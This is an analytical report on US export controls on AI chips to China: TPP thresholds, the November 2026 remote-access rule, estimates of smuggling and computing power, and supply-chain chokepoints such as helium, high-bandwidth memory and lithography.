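The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a speed means little without the bit length. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers, and both give a TPP of 15,832. If a chip's TPP varies with bit length, the highest value counts. TPP excludes the doubled speeds that chip makers often advertise, which their chips reach only by skipping zeros in the data.

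The United States requires a licence to export a data-centre chip to China if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some weaker chips also need a licence, depending on their performance per square millimetre. A chip as large as Nvidia's H20 needs one if its TPP is 2,400 or more. Since January 2026, chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip can read its memory) under 6,500 gigabytes per second have qualified for case-by-case review.

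| Nvidia chip | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Sale to a buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 GB/s | Under the performance limits, but the government added a licence requirement in April 2025 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 GB/s | Licence, case-by-case review |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Licence, presumption of denial |

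Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market, so it falls just under the limit. The chip also shows the weakness of TPP as a measure, because it has only 15% of the H200's TPP but 83% of its memory bandwidth. Training depends heavily on raw calculation, but inference depends more on reading the weights from memory quickly, so the H20 is much better at inference than its TPP suggests. The government cited how fast the H20 moves data when it told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence after all.

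BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which set the January limits, names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of qualifying chips. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so officials probably chose the limits to fit chips they had already decided to allow.

### How the rules changed from 2022 to 2026

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
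| October 2022 | The United States starts requiring licences for advanced AI chips bound for China |
| November 2023 | Stricter limits take effect, and the licence requirement extends to Chinese companies' operations in other countries |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
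| January 2026 | Case-by-case review begins for the H200 and similar chips, with a volume cap and a 25% tariff |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need a licence |
| 19 November 2026 | The remote-access rule takes effect |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with each other. Nvidia responded with the H800, which calculated as fast as its best chip at the time but exchanged data more slowly. The next rule dropped the data-exchange test, so the H800 needed a licence too. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) said the aim was to restrict China's ability to get technology to modernise its military.

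The 2023 rule also required a licence for advanced chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company planned to use them. The embargoed countries, listed as Country Group D:5, number more than 20 and include China, Iran and North Korea. Without this provision, a Chinese company could have avoided the controls by setting up a subsidiary in Singapore.

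BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have gone much further. It sorted countries into tiers with different licence requirements for chips and added controls on some closed models' weights. Industry and allied governments protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), and the new administration declined to enforce the framework.

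That decision left exporters unsure whether the older headquarters requirement had lapsed too, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into its own worldwide system. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that it had not. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) agrees that the guidance settled the ambiguity. But for a year, some sellers may honestly have believed that they could supply a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence. The guidance let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

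### What a buyer in China has to accept

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow H200 sales to China, according to the law firm Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Under the policy that followed in January, an applicant must show that American customers won't have to wait longer for their chips, and that production for China won't take up factory capacity needed for American orders. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. As American customers move on to newer chips, the cap on an older one will stop growing.

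An independent laboratory in the United States also has to test a sample from each batch. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, and Covington expects them to incur a 25% tariff on entry. That would add $7,500 to the cost of a $30,000 chip. The tariff would raise money from sales that the US government can't tax as exports, because the Constitution forbids export taxes.

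The buyer must also screen its own customers. The application has to list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or with a parent company in one of them. Officials were therefore already worried about rented access, but only to chips that the Chinese buyer would own.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China, so a Chinese company has a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because the United States has far more influence over a data centre in Malaysia and could press the Malaysian government to inspect it. BIS may have kept the presumption because chips sent directly from Taiwan to Malaysia would avoid the American laboratory and the tariff.

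### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could usually rent it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The chips stayed where they were, and the customer received only the results of the calculations. Critics called this the "cloud loophole". The House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give BIS power over remote access, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

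BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which doesn't depend on the bill, regulates the chips rather than the rental itself. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking.

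The requirement also applies if a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company. Its owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. American export rules often exempt foreign-made products that contain only a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster notes that this exemption doesn't apply to this requirement.

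A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the TPP of the chips involved. Dividing by each chip's score gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s, or 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

For comparison, DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP per chip as H200s and a combined TPP of about 32 million. The training took 2.79 million chip-hours. A company with 757 H200s, just under the limit, would need about five months to do the same work. The limit could therefore obstruct training of a leading model, but it would not stop a patient company from training a model on the scale of V3.

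The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network as if they were one, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a large cluster between neighbouring buildings. A company might still rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one large model across these sites, but it could use the chips to answer requests from millions of users, since each copy of a model needs only a few chips. The rule is meant to limit both the training and the running of advanced models, but it will probably limit training more effectively.

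The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers these less of a security threat. The exemption could be hard to police, because some Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, run online shops and also develop leading AI models. A data centre operator would have to know whether such a company was using the chips for recommendations or to develop AI models.

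A second part of the rule applies to where chips are sent, regardless of who rents them. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the rule lists as having a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent can receive chips in these five countries without this licence if the exporter meets reporting requirements, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

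The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to licence requirements to get advanced chips made and packaged in foreign factories. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which had remained in the regulations since May 2025.

News reports differ on the rule's scope. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes the restrictions as covering data centres in embargoed countries and says companies with pending chip sales have 90 days to get a licence. Under the rule's text, the restrictions depend on where the customer is headquartered, regardless of the data centre's location. The 90 days apply to data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to the affected companies.

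BIS's press release is dated 15 November, and the bureau filed the rule for public inspection on 16 November. The rule took effect when the government published it on 19 November, so the 90 days end on 17 February 2027. Anyone can comment on the rule until 19 January. According to Morrison Foerster, some shipments already on their way have a separate 30-day grace period.

### A Chinese company rents a cluster in Malaysia

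Suppose a Chinese AI developer wants to use 2,000 H200s in a Malaysian company's data centre. The chips' combined TPP is 2,000 × 15,832, or about 31.7 million.

Before 19 November 2026, American controls did not require a licence to sell the chips to Malaysian buyers. The Malaysian company could therefore buy them and, relying on the bureau's opinions of 2009 and 2014, rent them to the Chinese developer. If the developer had tried to buy the same chips for its own data centre next door, the seller would have needed a licence and would probably not have got one. The developer would have had the same computing power under either arrangement.

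Under the new rule, the seller needs a licence both because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the Chinese customer will use far more than 12 million TPP. Officials will review the rental case by case and could approve it, perhaps with conditions. Under the rule as written, renting is still easier than buying.

If the chips were already running for the Chinese developer when the rule came out, the Malaysian company must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue the service or "face future export restrictions". That threat can matter even to a Malaysian company that has never signed a contract with anyone in the United States, because it will want more chips and has no equally good supplier elsewhere.

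Small changes in the case lead to different results:

- If the developer rents only 700 H200s, their aggregate TPP is about 11.1 million, and the rental needs no licence. If it later expands to 800, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs one.
- If an American cloud company owns the data centre, the chips can enter Malaysia without the new country licence. The rental to the Chinese developer still needs a licence.
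- If the customer uses the chips only to recommend products in an online shop, the size of the rental doesn't matter.
- If the developer moves its headquarters to Singapore but a company in Beijing still owns it, nothing changes, because the rule also looks at the ultimate parent.

### Is the rule well designed?

The American government defends the rule by arguing that access to a chip is as useful as possession of it. BIS warns that rented computing power could help a rival develop weapons of mass destruction, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. BIS (2026) says the rule treats remote access more like physical shipments. The Malaysian case suggests this is a good argument, because a control that stops a company from buying 2,000 chips does little for security if the company can rent them in a nearby country.

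A government could instead argue that renting is safer than selling. The operator of a data centre can see how much computing a customer uses and can cut the customer off, which nobody can do with chips in the customer's own building. Under case-by-case review, officials could approve rentals that come with monitoring. But the rule requires a licence before it is clear what officials will approve, so data centres can't yet tell whether to plan on keeping their Chinese customers.

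Exporters and data-centre companies complain about having to investigate who directly or indirectly owns each customer. A small cloud company may find it hard to trace a tenant's ownership through several layers of holding companies. Morrison Foerster advises its clients to consider commenting on the 12-million limit and on how the rule adds up linked data centres. An operator with several connected sites may have to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, making it harder to shift work when a site fails.

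Morrison Foerster also calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of past rentals to Chinese companies "contestable". A company that relied on the old opinions may therefore have to worry about deals it has already made.

The government issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. BIS states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the bureau to issue it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen this happen before. The officials who will have to interpret the rule for exporters did not write it, though that doesn't make the rule wrong.

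The five listed countries probably find the exemption for American companies the hardest part to accept. Amazon can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a country licence, while a Malaysian competitor cannot. The United States makes this distinction because it can punish an American parent company much more easily than a foreign one, but the rule still gives American cloud companies an advantage in the host countries' own markets. The Commerce Department has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system, so a government could face penalties for what private companies do on its territory.

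China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). China could retaliate strongly, including by using its control over the supply of several minerals.

Trump's November meeting with China's president, Xi Jinping, does not appear to have changed the chip rules. The remote-access rule took effect as scheduled. Either side could still bargain over it before the February deadline. U.S. officials decide on rentals case by case, so they could also relax or tighten the policy without changing the rule.

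## What have the chip controls done to AI development?

The remote-access rule is only weeks old, so most of the evidence about chip controls comes from earlier rules. Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones, although smuggled and rented chips make up much of what they have. It is harder to say how much this has slowed Chinese AI, because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built with all the chips they wanted.

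### How much computing power does each country have?

Researchers usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022 and has the same TPP as the H200. A B200 has 2.3 times the H100's TPP, so it counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate relies on customs records, which are a good source because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan and then export them. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models, according to 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, so the gap is still growing.

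These figures count chips by location and leave out those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, included rentals in an October 2026 estimate. It expected Chinese AI companies to have 4.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, 24% rented abroad and 22% smuggled, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. The other 54% includes both Chinese chips and Nvidia chips that China bought legally, such as the H20, so China's dependence on Nvidia is greater than the 46% in the article's headline.

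Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also several times more powerful on average. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei would produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million, so Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Nvidia's production in 2026 alone would be five times the total AI computing power that IFP expects Chinese companies to have at the end of that year.

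Huawei's best chip of 2026, the Ascend 950DT, does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, though its memory is about as fast. Huawei partly compensates by connecting more chips into one system, 384 in last year's version compared with 72 in Nvidia's. But its software is less mature, so the chips probably spend more time waiting for data than Nvidia's do.

Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will supply enough for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and most of the rest use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

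Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to chips abroad, 정 reports, and Zhipu has had trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November. Companies have reason to exaggerate a rule's effects if they want it relaxed, but also to hide their weaknesses if they need investors. In January, long before the new rule, some Chinese technology leaders were already playing down expectations, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026).

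### Smuggling

Most of the cases that investigators can document in detail are small. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 suspicious shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. In October 2026, Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million worth of AI servers that the shipper had declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026).

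Prosecutors allege smuggling on a much larger scale. In March 2026 American authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that they are accused of using false documents to send servers to China through other Asian countries, and dummy equipment to pass inspections. The indictment states that $510 million worth of servers reached China, though other passages suggest the total was at least half of the $2.5 billion.

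Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is the most disputed case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, as Grunewald (2026) explains in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the American government's request and found about 86,000 of them. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but did not say how many were there. Two of the eight data-centre operators Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips, and the US Justice Department is investigating.

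Megaspeed also rented chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal before November. Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. Even if the missing chips were in Southeast Asia all along, Chinese companies may have been using many of them.

This dispute affects estimates of the total. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists alleged cases from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed and Super Micro account for almost 90% of that. Epoch AI reduces the figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then increases it to allow for undetected smuggling. Its estimate is very uncertain because it assumes only that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of the total.

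Epoch AI checks this estimate against a second one from the Chinese side, which multiplies the number of black-market sellers by how much each seems to sell. The first method gives a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. Combining them gives 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because the two methods share some of their evidence, their agreement supports the estimate slightly less than it would if they were independent.

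Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips accounted for about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but roughly a third of China's.

### The 1.5-gigawatt estimate

The research company SemiAnalysis has published a higher estimate. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), published on 12 November, said that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. This excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules, such as the H20. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) presented some of the evidence on 4 December.

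SemiAnalysis compares the number of AI chips the supply chain produces with the number it can find in data centres outside China. The first number is far larger, and SemiAnalysis concludes that many of the missing chips went to China. It sells the model behind this comparison to subscribers and keeps many of its sources private, so outsiders can't check most of the calculation.

China's trade statistics show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan's do, because Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made. If a server goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, since it includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Licensed H200 chips would also widen it, because they pass through the United States for testing.

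The prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be

$11 billion ÷ $400,000 × 8 = 220,000 chips.

Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts 1.5 gigawatts into as many as 1.5 million chips by assuming that each chip uses one kilowatt. If each chip's share of cooling and other equipment is included, 1.5 kilowatts may be more realistic, which would reduce the total to one million. Either way, the public trade data for 2026 accounts for less than a quarter of the estimate. The rest depends on earlier years and on the private model, including what Nanos and colleagues believe is the largest source, chips re-exported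 from the United States.

According to a separate Epoch AI analysis, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. This gap supports SemiAnalysis's method more than its total.

| Source | Period | Smuggled to China |
|---|---|---|
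| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| IFP, as 정 reports | To the end of 2026 | About 1 million H100-equivalents |
| Patel and colleagues | To November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts, perhaps 1 to 1.5 million chips |

Some chips also reached Chinese companies because of the year of confusion about the rules for their foreign subsidiaries. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that a source in the supply chain told Reuters the number was in the hundreds of thousands. Those chips may have stayed in countries like Malaysia, so they don't belong in the table.

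The United States is trying to enforce its rules better by increasing the number of export control officers abroad from eight last year to 20 by the end of 2026. It wants 65 a year after that. Even 65 would be very few for a trade that involves thousands of companies.

### Nvidia's position in China

Nvidia's share of China's market for AI accelerator servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese chip makers had 41%, according to *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). American rules forced Nvidia to withdraw one product after another, but Beijing also discouraged purchases. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. It has since held back approval for large-scale imports of the H200.

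Mills reports that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November. That number is hard to believe, since the chips would have cost $18 billion at $30,000 each. Nvidia's licensed sales of Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China came to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new licences.

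On 17 November Nvidia told analysts that it was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China, although the American government still allowed the sales. It left those sales out of its forecast. Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was causing major changes in the company's market.

The remote-access rule has also disrupted business elsewhere in Asia. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. Nanos and colleagues add that Dell and Super Micro have told customers there they can't deliver servers already on order, that banks have paused loans, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The Emirati company DAMAC, which reportedly supplies Alibaba with computing power, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia the day after the rule took effect.

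Before the rule, IFP expected Chinese companies to have 8.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented abroad. If these rentals stopped completely, the companies would have 6 million, about a third less than expected but still more than they have now. The actual loss will depend on how many licences American officials grant.

### What a gap between models can and can't show

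Chinese models are much closer to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. *US vs China* reports that the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 percentage points apart on Arena in Stanford's AI Index 2026. Arena is a public site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, so it measures preference, not how well a model completes a long task. The index also came out before this autumn's strongest models. More recent commentators put the American lead at several months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sees it growing to nine months, from between three and six, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

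The size of the gap between American and Chinese models doesn't show whether the controls work. Without them, Chinese companies might have been ahead by now, in which case even a small American lead would mean the controls had a big effect. Or they might have been nine months behind anyway, because they have less money to spend. Talent, better algorithms and distillation also affect a model's score. Some Chinese successes came from chips bought before the rules tightened, such as the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3.

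A fair test of the chip controls would compare China today with a China that had the same engineers, money and government since 2022 but could buy any chip it could afford. It would also have to estimate how much less Huawei would have sold, and what American companies would have done with fewer chips. TSMC's production lines are full, so many of the chips sold to China would have come out of American companies' supply.

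Nobody can observe how AI would have developed without the chip controls, but IFP modelled part of the question in 2025. It forecast that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If the US government allowed Nvidia to sell its B30A, a Blackwell chip, in China, the advantage would fall to less than four times. In the most extreme export scenario, China would obtain slightly more than the United States. These forecasts cover chips, and estimating the effect on AI models would require further assumptions.

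### Do the controls slow China down?

The best argument that the controls slow Chinese AI development is that Chinese companies are short of good chips. They would not pay smugglers up to twice the normal price, or run their models in Malaysia, if they could get enough at home. Huawei can't fill the gap, as McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and American rules also restrict the machines and memory it would need. A developer with fewer chips has to run fewer experiments and wait longer for each large training run, and Moonshot expects this to happen.

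The chip controls may also have had a larger effect than model scores indicate. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that total computing power would still matter greatly. A company can train one excellent model with a fairly small share of a country's chips, but it needs far more to run that model for hundreds of millions of people or to run large numbers of AI agents.

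This argument is convincing about the quantity of computing power but less convincing about the best models. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders despite four years of controls, partly by getting more out of each chip. They publish many of these methods, and Patel and colleagues point out that American start-ups use them too.

### Do they make China self-sufficient sooner?

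Until 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to buy Huawei chips, because Nvidia's were better and programmers already knew Nvidia's software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will keep choosing Western chips when they can get them. The controls took that choice away, which gave Huawei paying customers who also have to find and fix the bugs.

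There are signs that China's shift to its own chips is working. Chinese chips now run popular models and are beginning to train some, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as still needing scrutiny. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would grow from 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

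Beijing wanted its own chip industry before the controls and has turned down Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. The controls probably strengthened its determination to build one, but relaxing them now would not restore Nvidia's old position in China.

Extra demand also can't produce extra chips while memory is scarce. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, keeping Nvidia out of China doesn't increase Huawei's output this year. But it gives Huawei and its suppliers the income and confidence to build factories that will produce more in several years. The controls can therefore slow Chinese AI in the 2020s while strengthening Chinese chip makers in the 2030s.

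Epoch AI's projections fit this timing: it expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. The weakness of Huawei's individual chips then becomes the bigger problem, and Epoch AI expects them to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked layers of circuits for 2030, which would fit in more transistors without the most advanced machines. Forecasts beyond then are little more than guesses, but one commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China could overtake the United States after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet lithography while American data centres run short of electricity.

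Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile for the United States depends on when a lead in AI matters most. A stronger Huawei in 2032 would be a minor drawback if the next three years are decisive, as people who expect AI to automate its own research tend to think, but it could be a major one if the competition lasts for decades. The tradeoff also depends on the product. Selling China finished chips would take customers away from Huawei, while selling it memory or chipmaking machines would help Huawei make more chips of its own.

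## Which other parts of the hardware supply chain can rivals cut off?

A rival can also withhold what is needed to make AI chips. Chip makers depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines, South Korean memory and Chinese minerals. Until March 2026, they also depended on Qatar for a great deal of helium. The damage from a cut-off depends mainly on how long buyers' stocks last and how soon they can find another supplier.

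| Chokepoint | Who can cut it off | How long stocks last | How long a replacement takes | Used or threatened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helium from the Gulf | Iran, by closing the Strait of Hormuz | Weeks to months | Months to reroute supplies | Cut off since March 2026 |
| High-bandwidth memory | The United States, through export controls on Korean makers | Over a year for Huawei, with smuggling | Several years | Used against China since December 2024 |
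| Lithography machines | The Netherlands, under American pressure | Installed machines run for years | 2028 to 2030 at the earliest for China | Used against China since 2019 |
| Rare earths and gallium | China | Weeks to months | Years | Used, then partly suspended |
| Advanced chip making in Taiwan | China, by blockade or invasion | Weeks | Many years | Threatened |

### Helium from the Gulf

Chip makers need helium most when they etch circuits, because it lets them control the temperature of the silicon wafer precisely, according to Scientific American. Producers get helium mainly from natural gas, so a country that stops processing gas also stops producing it. Qatar supplied about 30% of the world's helium.

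Iranian drones and missiles hit Qatar's Ras Laffan gas complex at the start of the war, and its owner halted production on 2 March 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reports. More missiles hit the complex on 18 March and cut Qatar's capacity to produce liquefied natural gas by 17%, possibly for up to five years, according to QFC, the country's financial centre.

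Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which stranded about 200 of the special containers that carry helium. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, warned in the Oman Observer's *A helium shortage threatens the chip industry* that moving, refilling and delivering them could take months. Buyers can't easily stockpile liquid helium because it slowly boils away.

Taiwan looked especially vulnerable because it bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, a category that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). Other governments then made the shortage worse by protecting their own users. Russia restricted helium exports in April, and China temporarily banned them on 10 July (Hsiao, 2026, *China's temporary helium export ban signals fears*).

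Yet the helium shortage does not seem to have stopped chip production. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November, with Qatar's supply still missing, the chemist Sophia Hayes had not heard of any chip company closing a plant (Marketplace, 2026, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?*). Polar Semiconductor, an American chip maker, said one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries. SK Hynix had said in March that there was "almost no chance" of the shortage affecting it. Companies have good reason to reassure their investors, but the world's foundries also took in about $53 billion in revenue in the second quarter, which would have been difficult if factories had been idle.

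Chip makers probably coped because helium is a tiny part of what a chip costs, so they could outbid most other buyers. They have no good substitute for it. Moses Chan, a physicist, told Marketplace that neon might cost 10,000 times as much. They also now depend more on the United States, which sold off its national helium reserve in 2024. *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors* (St. John, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department listed helium as a critical material in October 2026, making more federal financing available to producers. European buyers have fewer options because sanctions bar them from buying Russian helium (Fortune, 2026).

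### Memory from South Korea

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, sell over 80% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. South Korea has not cut off anyone's supply on its own initiative. The United States decides whether China may buy this memory, because in December 2024 it extended its export controls to cover it, including memory that South Korean companies make with American technology.

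The controls have had more effect than the loss of Qatari helium because China has no other large supplier of memory. Huawei still depends partly on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled.

Everyone else is short of memory too, though no government caused that shortage. AI companies have ordered so much that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of all memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) reports that IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 and shipments of phones and computers to fall by about 14%. By these figures, ordinary demand has done more visible damage than Iran's closure of the strait did by disrupting helium supplies.

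A phone maker in this shortage can still get memory if it pays enough, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to build factories, whereas Huawei can't legally buy the restricted memory at any price. The shortage also makes a hostile cut-off more dangerous, because if a war or an accident closed one of SK Hynix's factories, its competitors would have little spare capacity to replace the lost output.

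### Lithography machines from the Netherlands

The Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, and American pressure has strongly influenced its decisions. It has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Since 2023 it has also required licences for the better machines of the previous generation, which use deep ultraviolet light.

A ban on selling new lithography machines works slowly. A chip factory can use a machine for decades if it can get spare parts and maintenance, and Chinese companies bought many of the older machines while they could. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. A ban on servicing the machines China already has would hurt it much sooner than a ban on new ones.

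China is trying to build its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. After that, China would still have to turn the prototype into machines that run reliably all day in a factory.

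### Chinese minerals and the trade truce

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets, and produces nearly all of the world's raw gallium. Lithography machines and hard drives contain rare-earth magnets, while power electronics and the lasers in data-centre networks use gallium. These products need only small quantities, but new mines and refineries take years to build.

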